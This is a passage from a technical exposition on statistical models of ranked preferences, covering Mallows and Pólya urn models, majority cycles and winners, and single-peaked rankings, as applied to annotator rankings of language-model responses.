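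The normalized version can be pictured roughly as adding responses of random quality, some of them nearly as good as the best. Boehmer and colleagues had no theorem to support this picture, so they tested it by simulation. They drew 100 rankings of 200 options, deleted options at random, and counted how many rankings put the most popular remaining option first. The counts were nearly the same as when they drew shorter rankings directly from the normalized version, but very different under the classic version. Even in the normalized version, the match cannot be exact. If C is deleted from the central ranking A, B, C, D with φ = 0.5, annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.667 but B to D with probability 0.762, and a Mallows model of the remaining options requires these to be equal.

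For language models, the better version depends on where the extra responses come from. A developer who samples more responses from the same model gets both good and bad ones, which suits the normalized version. The classic version would suit a developer who deliberately kept adding worse responses. Boehmer and colleagues generally recommend the normalized version, partly because sports and music rankings resemble it more closely, but they suggest that the classic one may fit lists of top products, where each addition should be worse than those already listed. The choice also matters for majority winners, because fixed φ is like the Luce model in the previous section with weights that halve at each step, while fixed norm-φ is like the one with bounded weights.

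### More than one central ranking

In a single Mallows model with φ below 1, for every pair of alternatives, most people agree with the central ranking, so the model cannot represent opposed camps. Suppose 60% of a population holds the ranking A, B, C and the other 40% holds C, B, A, with no noise. The best-fitting single Mallows model has the centre A, B, C and φ of about 0.72. It makes C, B, A the least likely ranking, with a probability below 10%, although 40% of the population holds it. If the camps are equal, the best fit is φ = 1, which is the same as for a population that ranks uniformly at random.

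A *mixture* of Mallows models allows several central rankings. Each annotator belongs to group k with probability wₖ and draws a ranking from a Mallows model with that group's centre and dispersion:

P(ranking) = w₁P₁(ranking) + … + w_K P_K(ranking).

If two equal groups have opposite central rankings, A, B, C and C, B, A, and φ = 0.5 in both, each central ranking has probability 3/14 and each of the other four has probability 1/7. Every pair is split evenly, as under IC, but the two central rankings are still more common than the rest. Szufa (2024), in *Map of Elections*, generated such populations by reversing some of the rankings from a normalized Mallows model, then plotted them with similar rankings close together. The plots show two separate clouds of points, with noise moving the points in each cloud towards the other.

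A mixture can produce a majority cycle. Three equal groups centred on the rankings of the cyclic profile, each with φ = 0.5, give majorities of 52.4% for A over B, B over C and C over A. A single Mallows model cannot produce such a cycle in the population, as opposed to a finite sample.

The groups can also share a centre and differ only in dispersion. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026) uses this kind of mixture for applicants to schools, with one central ranking for each district-like subdivision and several levels of noise around it. The same structure could describe careful and careless annotators who apply one standard.

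This flexibility makes mixtures hard to estimate. In *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models*, Liu and Moitra (2018) gave the first algorithm that provably recovers any fixed number of groups in time polynomial in the number of options. It requires the groups to be distinguishable and at least 10k² options for k groups, or 40 for two groups. They also proved that, in the worst case, it takes at least (1/μ)²ᵏ⁻¹ rankings to recover each group's distribution to within an error μ, the largest difference in the probability of any event. For an error of 0.1, this is 1,000 rankings for two groups and 100,000 for three. Easier cases need fewer, but rankings of four responses by a handful of annotators cannot reveal much about the annotators' groups.

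List length also affects mixtures. If φ stays fixed as responses are added, two randomly chosen centres still differ on about half of all pairs, but the rankings around each centre differ from it on a shrinking share. Boehmer and colleagues therefore warn that longer lists alone make the groups easier to tell apart.

### Agreement that varies along the ranking

The basic model also uses one level of noise for the whole ranking. Swapping the two best responses reduces a ranking's probability by the same factor as swapping the two worst. Real annotators may order the top responses more carefully, or may easily spot the best and worst responses while ordering the middle almost at random.

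Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci addressed this in the 1980s by splitting the ranking into stages, each with its own dispersion. As Marden explains, an annotator chooses the best response first, then the next best, and so on. At each stage, the chosen response moves up past the remaining ones that the central ranking places above it. To turn A, B, C, D, E into B, D, E, C, A, for example, B moves up one place, D two, E two and C one. The total, 6, is the swap distance between the two rankings. If every stage has the same dispersion, the result is the Mallows model.

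With three responses, if the dispersion is 0.2 at the first stage and 1 at the second, annotators choose A as the best 81% of the time, and when they do, they are equally likely to rank the other two in either order. A Mallows model with a single φ cannot produce this pattern.

*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) proposes a way to train language models on ranked responses in which both the central ranking and the dispersion depend on the prompt.

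Repeated insertion is even more flexible if the insertion probabilities can take any values. *Conditional independence and graphical models for rankings* (2026) gives the number of free parameters in this family as n(n − 1)/2 for a fixed insertion order. For ten responses that is 45, compared with 9 for the stage-by-stage model and 1 for the Mallows model. Three annotators who each rank the ten responses once provide only three observations of where each response is inserted, far too few to estimate 45 probabilities well.

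## Majority winners and cycles under the Mallows model

Under impartial culture (IC), a long list of responses almost always contains a majority cycle and almost never has a majority winner. The Mallows model can separate these two results. What happens depends on whether the annotators or the responses become more numerous, and on whether φ or the normalized dispersion stays fixed. For φ below 1 and at least three annotators:

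| What grows | What stays fixed | Chance of a cycle | Chance of a majority winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Responses and φ | Tends to 0 | Tends to 1 |
| Responses | Annotators and φ | Tends to 1 | Stays above a positive level |
| Responses | Annotators and normalized dispersion | Tends to 1 | Tends to 0 |

The second and third rows follow from known properties of the model by short arguments. The argument for the last entry in the table is complete only for three annotators and is a heuristic for larger panels.

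### More annotators

For φ below 1 the population's majorities all follow the central ranking, and with enough annotators the panel's majorities do too. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent votes strays from its expected value, gives an idea of how many are enough. An annotator prefers the better of two neighbours with probability 1/(1 + φ), so the chance that it fails to win a majority of m annotators is at most

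exp(−m(1 − φ)² / (2(1 + φ)²)).

With 100 annotators, the bound on the chance of failure is 0.4% at φ = 0.5, but at φ = 0.9 it is 87%, which guarantees very little. The actual chances, counting ties as failures, are about 0.04% and 33%. At φ = 0.9, annotators prefer the better neighbour only 52.6% of the time, so bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 3,300 annotators, compared with 83 at φ = 0.5.

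Multiplying the bound by the number of pairs gives a bound on the chance that any pair's majority departs from the central ranking. The number of pairs grows with the square of n, but the bound for each pair shrinks exponentially in m, so the panel needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. At φ = 0.5, 123 annotators give at least a 95% chance that every majority among 10 responses follows the central ranking, and 291 are enough for 1,000 responses. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah proved in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* that logarithmic growth is enough for every voting rule that returns the majority order when there is one, and that no rule can do better asymptotically.

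*Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* calls the large-panel limit "trivial" because the probability that the top response in the central ranking is the majority winner tends to 1. The paper suggests that this is why majority winners under the Mallows model have received little attention. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari's general formula for independent voters gives the same limit. Under that formula, the limiting probability can be strictly between 0 and 1 only if the population is exactly tied on some pair, and no pair is tied when φ is below 1.

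The speed of convergence is less obvious. For three responses and a large panel, *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* gives the chance that the top response fails to win as approximately

√(2/(πm)) × φ^⌈m/2⌉/(1 − φ) × (2/(1 + φ))ᵐ.

When the top response fails, it is usually because it does not beat the second. At φ = 0.5 with 100 annotators, the formula gives a 0.044% chance of failure, barely more than the chance of not beating the second response. Each further annotator reduces the chance of failure by about 6% on average at φ = 0.5, but by only 0.14% at φ = 0.9. Panels with an odd number of annotators again do slightly better than those with an even number.

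The paper compares the formula with exact calculations and with simulations of 10,000 profiles per panel size, all at φ = 0.5, and finds good agreement. When annotators are noisier, the formula needs larger panels to be accurate. At φ = 0.9 with 100 annotators, it gives a 69% chance of failure, but the true chance cannot be above about 55%. The paper also calculates how often the worst of three responses becomes the majority winner. At φ = 0.5, this chance shrinks by about 16% with each added annotator, so a large panel is much less likely to choose the worst response than to miss the best.

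None of this says much about a panel of three. For three responses and three annotators, adding up the six-ranking probabilities of the Mallows model gives the exact chance of a cycle:

6φ⁴ / ((1 + φ)²(1 + φ + φ²)³).

The chance of a cycle is 1 in 18, or 5.6%, at φ = 1. It falls to 5.5% at φ = 0.9, 3.1% at φ = 0.5 and 0.04% at φ = 0.1. Adding two annotators lowers the chance to 2.8% at φ = 0.5 but raises it to 6.8% at φ = 0.9, similar to the rise from 5.6% to 6.9% under IC. When φ is close to 1, cycles therefore become more common as annotators are first added, and become rarer only once the panel is large enough for the population's slight leanings to outweigh chance.

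The decline also depends on having a single central ranking. For the earlier mixture of two equal groups with opposite centres and φ = 0.5, where every pair is tied, the large-panel formula of Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari gives a cycle probability of 8.6%, close to the 8.8% under IC. With three equal groups centred on the rankings of a cyclic profile, the probability tends to 1 as the panel grows, because the population's majorities form a cycle. These two mixtures are hard to tell apart with only three annotators, who form a cycle 5.2% of the time in the first and 5.9% in the second.

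### More responses with φ fixed

If the panel and φ stay fixed, cycles still become certain as the list of responses grows. This follows from a version of the argument that Liu and colleagues use for IC and the Luce model. Under IC the argument can use any groups of three responses, but under the Mallows model each group must be a block of neighbours in the central ranking (the first three responses, the next three, and so on).

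An annotator's orderings within these blocks are independent of one another, and each follows a Mallows model for three responses with the same φ. Each pair that the annotator orders differently from the centre lies either within one block or across two. Because the central ranking places every response in a higher block above every response in a lower one, the number of swapped pairs across blocks depends only on which places each block takes up in the annotator's list, not on the order inside any block. The weight φᵈ is therefore a product of one factor for the order inside each block and one factor for how the blocks interleave.

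*Pattern Avoidance for Random Permutations* (2015) lists both properties among the basic facts about the model. For any three neighbours A, B and C, it gives φ²/(1 + 2φ + 2φ² + φ³) as the probability of one of the orders two swaps from the centre. At φ = 0.5 this is 2/21, the same as for B, C, A in a list of only three responses.

With three annotators and φ = 0.5, then, each block forms a cycle with probability 3.1%, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one block does so is a lower bound on the chance of a cycle:

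| Responses | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 16% | 16% |
| 100 | 65% | 84% | 85% |
| 300 | 96% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The result still occurs when annotators agree closely, but it takes more responses. At φ = 0.1, where annotators prefer the better of two neighbouring responses 91% of the time, the bound reaches 50% at about 5,700 responses.

The argument works for any fixed panel of three or more annotators, except that a panel of four needs blocks of four. It is irrelevant in practice for large panels. With 100 annotators and φ = 0.5, a given block forms a cycle in fewer than one in seven million profiles, so the bound stays small until there are millions of responses.

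The same reasoning covers a case that Liu and colleagues leave open, where the numbers of annotators and responses both grow. The chance that a block is cyclic falls exponentially with m, while the number of blocks grows in proportion to n. For a fixed φ strictly between 0 and 1, cycles therefore become certain if m stays above the minimum but below a small enough multiple of log n. By the Hoeffding bound, they disappear if m exceeds a large enough multiple of log n.

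Majority winners behave differently. An annotator puts the top response of the central ranking first with probability

(1 − φ)/(1 − φⁿ),

which is never below 1 − φ. With three annotators and φ = 0.5, a majority winner therefore exists at least half the time for every n, by the same argument as for the Luce model in which each weight is half the one before.

The guarantee weakens as φ grows, but it never reaches zero, because all m annotators put the top response first with probability at least (1 − φ)ᵐ, regardless of the length of the list. As the list grows, cycles become certain, as they do under IC, but the probability of a majority winner no longer falls to zero.

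One half is a cautious figure, since a response can win without coming first in most lists. With three annotators, we can calculate a response's exact chance of winning by summing over the sets of responses that each annotator could place above it. At φ = 0.5, some response wins 96.9% of the time in a list of three, and this falls only to about 94% as the list grows without limit. In that limit, the top response wins 63% of the time, the second 22% and the third 7%. Under IC, the chance of a winner has already fallen to about 26% at 100 responses.

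The contrast is greater with larger panels. With 100 annotators and φ = 0.5, the top response is the majority winner more than 99.9% of the time, however long the list, yet a long enough list almost certainly also contains a cycle. The top response remains this likely to win in long lists because its chance of failing to beat a rival falls so quickly with the rival's distance down the central ranking that the total over all rivals stays finite.

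The two are compatible because the cycles form among responses close together in the central ranking, and most of them are far down the list. Bhatnagar and Peled (2013) prove in *Lengths of Monotone Subsequences in a Mallows Permutation* that a response lands t or more places from its central position with probability at most 2φᵗ. Its average displacement is at most 2φ/(1 − φ), or two places at φ = 0.5, regardless of n. Responses from opposite ends of a long list therefore almost never reverse their order.

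Long lists even have points that no cycle can cross. Suppose all the annotators fill their first k places with the first k responses of the central ranking, in whatever order. They then unanimously prefer every response in this group to every response outside it, so no cycle can include both. A single annotator does this with probability at least

(1 − φ)(1 − φ²)(1 − φ³) ⋯,

which is about 29% at φ = 0.5. Three annotators all do it about 2.4% of the time, so in a long list there is such a break roughly every 40 places. Under IC, by contrast, a single cycle usually runs through all the responses when there are many of them.

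Majorities also rarely depart from the central ranking. With three annotators, 100 responses and φ = 0.5, they do so on about 51 of the 4,950 pairs on average, or 1%. A reward that followed the central ranking would agree with the other 99%. However, the chance of a cycle is at least 65%, and any cycle means failure by the strict standard of Liu and colleagues.

### More responses with normalized dispersion fixed

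If the normalized dispersion stays fixed instead, φ approaches 1 roughly as 1 − h/n, where h is about 5.7 at a normalized dispersion of 0.5. The block argument still applies, and the rankings within each block of three responses approach uniform as n grows. With three annotators, each block's chance of a cycle approaches 1 in 18, so the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 at nearly the same rate as under IC.

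The first-place argument, however, no longer helps. At a normalized dispersion of 0.5, an annotator ranks the top response first with probability about 5.8/n in a long list of n responses, which is nearly six times the probability under IC but falls at the same rate. This suggests that majority winners behave as they do under IC. It does not prove that they disappear, because a response can win even when annotators rank it second or tenth, but a short argument confirms the IC behavior for three annotators.

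Moving one response to another place in a list changes the swap distance by at most n − 1, and therefore the ranking's probability by at most a factor of 1/φⁿ⁻¹. As n increases, this factor grows without limit if φ is fixed, but approaches eʰ if normalized dispersion is fixed, which is roughly 300 at a normalized dispersion of 0.5. With normalized dispersion fixed, every response therefore has a chance of order 1/n of landing in any given place, including the best response in last place. Bounded weights have the same effect in the Luce model.

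The earlier argument about the rivals ranked above a response therefore still applies. With three annotators, the sets of rivals above response A in two lists almost certainly overlap unless the product of their sizes is at most about n, which typically means that A has about √n rivals or fewer above it in each list. The probability that this happens in all three lists is of order n^(−3/2), so the chance that any response wins is of order n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, as under IC. For larger panels of m annotators, the same argument suggests the IC exponent 1 − m/⌈m/2⌉, but it is only a heuristic.

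The same exponent does not mean the same probability. A rough calculation for three annotators treats the responses near the top of each list as independent draws. If φ is close to 1 and the list is several times longer than 1/(1 − φ), it gives the chance of a majority winner as about

2.6 × √(1 − φ).

At a normalized dispersion of 0.5, this is about 6.3/√n, a little over twice the value under IC. With 1,000 responses, a winner would exist about 20% of the time, compared with 9% under IC. The formula also applies to both versions of the model. If φ stays at 0.99, the chance of a winner levels off at about 26%, but if φ keeps rising with n, the chance keeps falling.

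Boehmer and colleagues tested the difference by simulation, with 1,000 profiles for each length of list. They counted how often the top response of the central ranking was the majority winner and how often it won under the Borda rule, which gives a response n − i points for each ranking that places it i-th. As the list grew, both frequencies stayed roughly constant when φ was fixed and fell when normalized dispersion was fixed. The pattern was the same in profiles of 100 rankings when they tracked whichever response came first most often instead.

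These simulations support the contrast between the two versions, but they measure only how often the top response wins, not how often there is a winner. With normalized dispersion fixed, other responses increasingly win in place of the top one. For three annotators, the count above implies that the top response's chance of winning falls like n^(−3/2), much faster than the chance that there is a winner. The simulated frequency could therefore fall steeply while majority winners become rare much more slowly.

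Fixing the normalized dispersion also changes how many annotators it takes to recover the central ranking. An annotator ranks two neighbouring responses in their central order with probability only about h/(4n) above one half, so the number of annotators needed to order them reliably grows at least as fast as n² instead of log n. For 100 responses at a normalized dispersion of 0.5, it takes about 12,000 annotators to bring the Hoeffding bound on misordering one neighbouring pair down to 1%.

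## The Pólya urn model: rankings that get repeated

Annotators in a Mallows model agree because their rankings resemble a common one, but they rarely submit identical lists. With ten responses and φ = 0.5, two annotators give the same ranking about one time in 7,000. The *Pólya urn model* produces agreement through exact repetition. Each annotator either repeats a ranking already given or draws a new one uniformly at random. Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya published a description of this kind of process in 1923, drawing on earlier work, and researchers have since used it to model contagion.

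### The procedure

An urn starts with one copy of each of the n! rankings. The first annotator draws a ranking at random, submits it, and returns it to the urn with α × n! extra copies, where the *contagion parameter* α is zero or positive. Each later annotator does the same with the updated urn. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) defines the model this way, as does *Urn Models*, part of the documentation for the widely used sampling package PrefSampling.

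With three responses and α = 1, the urn starts with six rankings. If the first annotator draws B, A, C, six more copies of it go in, and seven of the twelve rankings in the urn are now B, A, C. The second annotator therefore repeats it with probability 7/12.

After i annotators, the urn holds n! original rankings and iα × n! extra copies. With probability 1/(1 + iα), the next annotator draws an original, which is the same as drawing a ranking uniformly at random. With probability iα/(1 + iα), the annotator draws an extra copy, which is the same as repeating the ranking of a randomly chosen earlier annotator. A program can apply these two rules without storing the urn, which for ten responses would start with more than 3.6 million rankings.

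An original can also match an earlier ranking by chance. The exact probability that the second annotator repeats the first is

(α + 1/n!)/(1 + α),

and for long lists the 1/n! is negligible. The expected number of different rankings among m annotators is then close to

1 + 1/(1 + α) + 1/(1 + 2α) + … + 1/(1 + (m − 1)α).

Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, give this sum as an upper bound. For long lists it produces the following figures:

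| α | Second annotator repeats the first | Eleventh annotator repeats an earlier ranking | Different rankings among 100 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 9% | 70 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 50% | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 5 |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 1.5 |

New rankings become rarer as the panel grows, so their number increases only logarithmically. At α = 1, going from 100 annotators to 1,000 raises the expected number of new rankings from 5.2 to 7.5.

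Each annotator's ranking is still uniformly distributed for any α, because nothing in the procedure favours one ranking over another. An annotator prefers A to B half the time, as under impartial culture (IC). The difference from IC appears only when we compare annotators of the same prompt. Two of them agree about A and B with probability (½ + α)/(1 + α), which is 50% at α = 0, 55% at α = 0.1 and 75% at α = 1.

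### IC and IAC as special cases

At α = 0, nothing is added to the urn, so every annotator draws from the same n! rankings, and the model is IC. At α = 1/n!, each draw adds one copy of the drawn ranking, and the model is impartial anonymous culture (IAC), in which every tally is equally likely.

To see why, write N for n! and a for the number of copies added, αN. If m₁ annotators hold the first ranking, m₂ the second and so on, the profile has probability

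∏ⱼ [1 × (1 + a) × … × (1 + (mⱼ − 1)a)] / [N × (N + a) × … × (N + (m − 1)a)],

where a ranking that nobody holds contributes a factor of 1. With a = 1, the numerator is m₁! × m₂! × …. The number of profiles that produce this tally is m!/(m₁! × m₂! × …), so the factorials cancel and every tally has the same probability. For three responses, the formula for the second annotator gives (1/6 + 1/6)/(7/6) = 2/7, the IAC figure from the first section. With ten responses, α = 1/n! is about 0.0000003, so a small panel under IAC almost never repeats a ranking by copying.

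Some papers give the number of copies, a, instead of α. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, define the model with a but note that it is usually a multiple of n!, since otherwise the amount of agreement depends on the length of the list. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) adds ten copies per draw in the setting it calls URN. With three responses, α is 1.67 and the second voter repeats the first voter's ranking 69% of the time. With five responses, α is 0.083 and the second voter repeats it 8% of the time. With ten responses, the same setting is practically IC for a small panel.

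### Influence or existing camps

The profiles this procedure generates can also arise among annotators who never communicate, although the procedure seems to describe people who influence one another. *Multi-district preference modelling* (2017) interprets it as describing such influence, with each colour of ball standing for a possible preference.

The argument starts from the fact that the order of the draws does not matter. With three responses, α = 1 and two different rankings, X and Y, the probability that three annotators submit X, X, Y is 1/6 × 7/12 × 1/18. For X, Y, X it is 1/6 × 1/12 × 7/18, the same product with two numerators exchanged. As Lackner and Lackner explain, the size of the urn depends only on how many annotators have drawn, and the number of copies of a ranking depends only on how many of them drew it. Any reordering of a profile is therefore as likely as the original.

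A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti covers every endless sequence of this kind. It implies that the urn is equivalent to a procedure with two steps:

1. Draw at random the share of the population that holds each of the n! rankings.
2. Let each annotator independently draw a ranking according to those shares.

For the urn, the shares in step 1 follow a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution for sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its density is proportional to

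∏ⱼ pⱼ^(1/(αn!) − 1),

where pⱼ is the share of ranking j. At α = 1/n! the exponent is zero, and all divisions of the population are equally likely, which is the large-group version of IAC. As α approaches zero, the shares all approach 1/n!, as under IC. When α is larger than 1/n!, the exponent is negative, so the density is highest where most shares are close to zero and a few rankings account for nearly everyone.

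"Contagion" is therefore only one possible explanation for repeated rankings. The annotators may have copied each other, or they may have come separately from a population that was already divided into camps. Neither the final tally nor a record of who submitted which ranking when can show which happened, because any given ordered list of rankings has the same probability under both procedures.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about votes between two options. In 1993, Sven Berg studied whether a majority is more accurate than an individual voter when votes follow a Pólya–Eggenberger distribution. The paper notes that his result depends only on the distribution of vote counts, not on the "micro-dynamics that generated it". It obtains the same family of distributions from a different model, in which voters adopt or oppose each other's opinions and some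 never change their minds.

Separate panels could settle whether agreement comes from existing camps or from influence among annotators. Suppose two groups of annotators rank the same long list of responses without any contact, and α = 1. If the population already has camps, both groups contain the same camps in the same proportions, and an annotator from one group matches an annotator from the other half the time. If the agreement comes from influence within each group, each group has its own urn, and annotators from different groups almost never match.

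A developer who wants to represent the wider public needs to know whether most of a panel shares a ranking because it is common in the population or because it spread from the first annotator to the others. In the second case, the agreement is evidence of one person's opinion rather than the population's.

### Cycles with three annotators

Three annotators cannot form a majority cycle if two of them hold the same ranking. Those two already form a majority on every pair, so the majority preferences follow their ranking from top to bottom. A cycle requires all three annotators to draw original rankings, which happens with probability

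1 × 1/(1 + α) × 1/(1 + 2α).

When they do, their rankings are independent and uniform. For any number of responses, then,

P(cycle) = P(cycle under IC) / ((1 + α)(1 + 2α)).

Setting n = 3 and α = 1/6 gives 1/18 × 36/56 = 2/56, which is the chance of a cycle under IAC.

Under IC, and under the Mallows model with any fixed φ strictly between 0 and 1, the chance of a cycle tends to 1 as responses are added. Under the urn model, repeated rankings keep the limit below 1. It is 1/((1 + α)(1 + 2α)), which is about 76% at α = 0.1 and about 17% at α = 1.

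Majority winners follow the opposite pattern. Whenever two annotators agree, their top response wins. The chance of a winner is therefore at least 24% at α = 0.1 and 5/6 at α = 1, however long the list. With 100 responses, a winner exists about 44% of the time at α = 0.1 and 88% at α = 1, compared with 26% under IC.

When three annotators rank a long list under the urn model and two of them give the same ranking, there are no cycles and a majority winner is guaranteed. Otherwise, all three rankings are unrelated, and the profile almost certainly has a cycle and no winner. The urn therefore almost never produces a majority winner together with cycles further down the list, whereas the Mallows model with φ fixed often does.

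### Larger panels

If more than half of a larger panel holds the same ranking, the majority preferences again follow it exactly. If the panel has an odd number of annotators and no ranking has a majority, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the list grows. We can line up the groups of annotators who share a ranking and count along the line until the total passes half of the panel. The group that takes the total past half, the groups before it and the groups after it form three blocs, each smaller than half, so any two blocs together have a majority. If the blocs order some three responses as in the cyclic profile from the first section, the majorities form a cycle, and in a long enough list this almost certainly happens for some triple. By the same argument about rivals used for IC, majority winners also disappear in these cases.

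As lists get longer, then, the chance of a cycle approaches the chance that no ranking has a majority. This is easy to calculate at α = 1. After the first draw, the urn holds as many extra copies of the first annotator's ranking as it does original rankings, and each later draw adds the same number of copies to one group or the other. In a panel of m annotators, the number who end up with the first annotator's ranking is therefore equally likely to be any number from 1 to m.

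Since the order of draws does not matter, the same holds for every annotator. So for each k, an average of one annotator belongs to a group of exactly k people, and the average number of such groups is 1/k. At most one group can hold a majority, so the chance that one does is the sum of 1/k over the majority sizes. For three annotators, this is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, as before. For five, it is 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or 78%. As the panel grows, the chance approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 69%.

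For other values of α, the average number of camps with a share close to x in a very large panel is proportional to

(1/α) × (1 − x)^(1/α − 1)/x.

Adding this up from one half to 1 gives the chance that one ranking has a majority, which is only 0.2% at α = 0.1. The chance of a cycle in a very long list is therefore:

| Annotators | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 17% |
| 5 | 89% | 22% |
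| 9 | 96% | 25% |
| Very large panel | 99.8% | 31% |

Under the urn model, adding annotators makes cycles more likely. An urn population usually has several camps, and a larger panel reflects that division more closely, whereas a large enough Mallows panel reveals the single central ranking. When no camp comes close to a majority of the population, two of three annotators may still agree by luck, but half of a large panel almost certainly will not.

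The chance of complete agreement falls in a similar way. At α = 1, all m annotators hold the same ranking with probability close to 1/m, so ten annotators are unanimous about 10% of the time. (Lackner and Lackner use such profiles in their lower bound on the chance that an urn profile is single-peaked.)

### Homogeneity and cycles with three responses

Berg introduced the urn to the study of majority cycles in *Paradox of voting under an urn model* (1985). He treated the number of added copies as a measure of *homogeneity*, or how similar the voters are, and related this measure to earlier ones. He also derived the Dirichlet distribution for large committees.

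One of those measures, from *Social homogeneity and Condorcet's paradox* (Fishburn and Gehrlein, 1980), is the sum of the squared shares of the six rankings of three options. It is the chance that two randomly chosen members of a large population hold the same ranking. Its average value in the urn model is (α + 1/n!)/(1 + α), with n = 3.

A more homogeneous population need not have fewer cycles. If three equal camps hold the three rankings of the cyclic profile, the homogeneity measure is 1/3 and a large panel is almost certain to form a cycle. The measure is also 1/3 if the camps hold A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C, but then A beats both B and C, so there is no cycle. Fishburn and Gehrlein showed that the most general condition under which more homogeneity always means fewer cycles is the *dual culture*, in which every ranking is as common as its reverse. To study other populations, they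 averaged over the ways of assigning a given set of shares to the rankings.

The urn does this averaging automatically, since it is indifferent about which rankings become popular. For a very large panel, the chance of a cycle among three responses can be found by adapting Guilbaud's formula, 1 − (3/π) arccos(√(1/3)). Under the urn, a random number C takes the place of 1/3:

P(cycle) = 1 − (3/π) × E[arccos(√C)],

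where C has a beta distribution with parameters 1/(6α) and 1/(3α). Its mean is always 1/3, and its spread grows with α. The formula works because the difference between the shares of two opposite rankings behaves like a normal variable whose variance is itself random. The results are:

| α | Three annotators | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (IC) | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 0.1 | 4.2% | 7.2% |
| 1/6 (IAC) | 3.6% | 6.25% |
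| 1 | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Cycles become rarer as α rises, but for any fixed α above zero they never disappear as the panel grows. Some of the populations that the urn generates have circular majorities, which remain however many rankings are sampled.

Later work looked at whether common voting rules find the majority winner when there is one. The *Condorcet efficiency* of a rule is how often it does so. Gehrlein and Lepelley (1999), in *Condorcet efficiencies under the maximal culture condition*, compare IC and IAC for three options. Their formulas and limits give these figures for a very large electorate:

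| Rule | IC | IAC |
|---|---|---|
| Most first places wins | 75.7% | 88.1% |
| Fewest last places wins | 75.7% | 63.0% |
| Drop the option with the fewest first places, then hold a majority vote | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Drop the option with the most last places, then hold a majority vote | 96.3% | 97.0% |

Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000), in *On the likelihood of Condorcet's profiles*, write that Condorcet efficiency increases with α, and call IC "a rather extreme case" that gives low values. The table supports this for three of the rules, but the efficiency of counting last places falls by almost 13 points. When nearly everyone holds the ranking A, B, C, for example, almost nobody puts A or B last, so counting last places hardly separates the two. If rankings are often repeated, asking annotators only for the worst response is therefore a poor way to find the majority winner, while asking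 only for the best works better than IC suggests.

In *Condorcet's Paradox and Group Coherence*, Gehrlein and Lepelley (2011) also report "some support" from such models for the intuition that voting paradoxes are related to how coherent a group's preferences are. The link is better supported for averages over many populations than for any particular population, as the example of the two sets of camps shows.

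### Exact copies and unrelated camps

The main objection to the urn model is that it leaves out people who share most of their preferences but differ on a few close calls. Members of a camp hold exactly the same ranking, down to the order of the worst responses, and the rankings of different camps are unrelated. About 95% of the time, two annotators from different camps who rank 100 responses disagree on between 43% and 57% of the 4,950 pairs.

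Faliszewski and colleagues illustrate this with maps on which each point is a ranking and similar rankings lie close together. At α = 1, their example with eight candidates and 1,000 voters contains only seven different rankings, so the map shows just seven isolated points. They call such profiles *fragmented*, with several popular views and no spectrum of opinion between them. They warn that researchers should use α = 1 "consciously", as many experiments do use it and the resulting elections are so particular. Some studies use smaller values, and at least one modified the model because the votes it produced were so strongly correlated.

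They also measure polarization by comparing how well one central ranking fits a profile with how well two do. The index is the reduction in total swap distance when a second centre is allowed, scaled so that it is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if two equal camps hold opposite rankings. In a collection of 292 generated and real-life elections, urn profiles with high α fell between agreement and polarization, while Mallows profiles fell between agreement and diversity. But two equal camps in an urn profile normally score only about 0.5, because their rankings are unrelated and so differ on about half of all pairs, while opposite rankings differ on all of them. The urn is therefore a poor model of a dispute in which one side likes what the other dislikes.

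Exact copying also matters for the results about cycles. Suppose two annotators belong to the same camp but each adds a little Mallows noise to its ranking, while a third annotator's ranking is unrelated. The two no longer agree on every pair, and the argument about blocks of neighbouring responses from the previous section applies again. Each block of three neighbours in the camp's ranking forms a cycle with probability

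(φ² + φ⁴) / ((1 + φ)²(1 + φ + φ²)²).

At φ = 0.1, where each of the two annotators misorders a given pair of neighbours only 9% of the time, this is 0.7%. The chance of at least one cycle is at least 49% with 300 responses and at least 90% with 1,000, and it tends to 1 as the list grows. Without noise, the same two annotators would rule out cycles. The limits of 1/6 and 76% for three annotators therefore hold only if people repeat rankings exactly.

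The result about majority winners is more robust. At φ = 0.1, both annotators put the camp's top response first at least 81% of the time, however long the list is, and that response is then the majority winner. With noisy copies, long lists often have a majority winner and almost certainly contain a cycle, as they do under the Mallows model with φ fixed.

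## Single-peaked models: rankings along one dimension

In the urn model, annotators from different camps hold unrelated rankings. In single-peaked models, all annotators place the responses along the same line but prefer different points on it. Some may hold exactly opposite rankings, but an odd number of annotators never produces a majority cycle and always produces a majority winner, however many responses they rank.

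### The axis

Suppose five responses contain the same information and differ only in length, from A, the shortest, to E, the longest. Their order from A to E is the *axis*. A ranking is *single-peaked* on this axis if, on each side of the annotator's favourite, responses closer to the favourite rank higher. An annotator whose favourite is C must rank B above A and D above E, but can rank any two responses on opposite sides of C in either order. The rankings C, B, D, A, E and C, D, E, B, A are single-peaked. The ranking C, E, D, B, A is not, because it puts E above D, which is on the same side of C and closer to it.

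The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked rankings in 1948, with quantities such as tax rates in mind. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives several equivalent definitions. Under the one that is simplest to check, a ranking is single-peaked if, out of any three responses, the one between the other two on the axis is never ranked lowest.

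Only the two ends of the axis can come last in the whole ranking. Once an annotator has put one of them last, the other responses form a shorter axis, and only its two ends can come next to last. There are two choices for every place except the first, so an axis permits 2ⁿ⁻¹ rankings:

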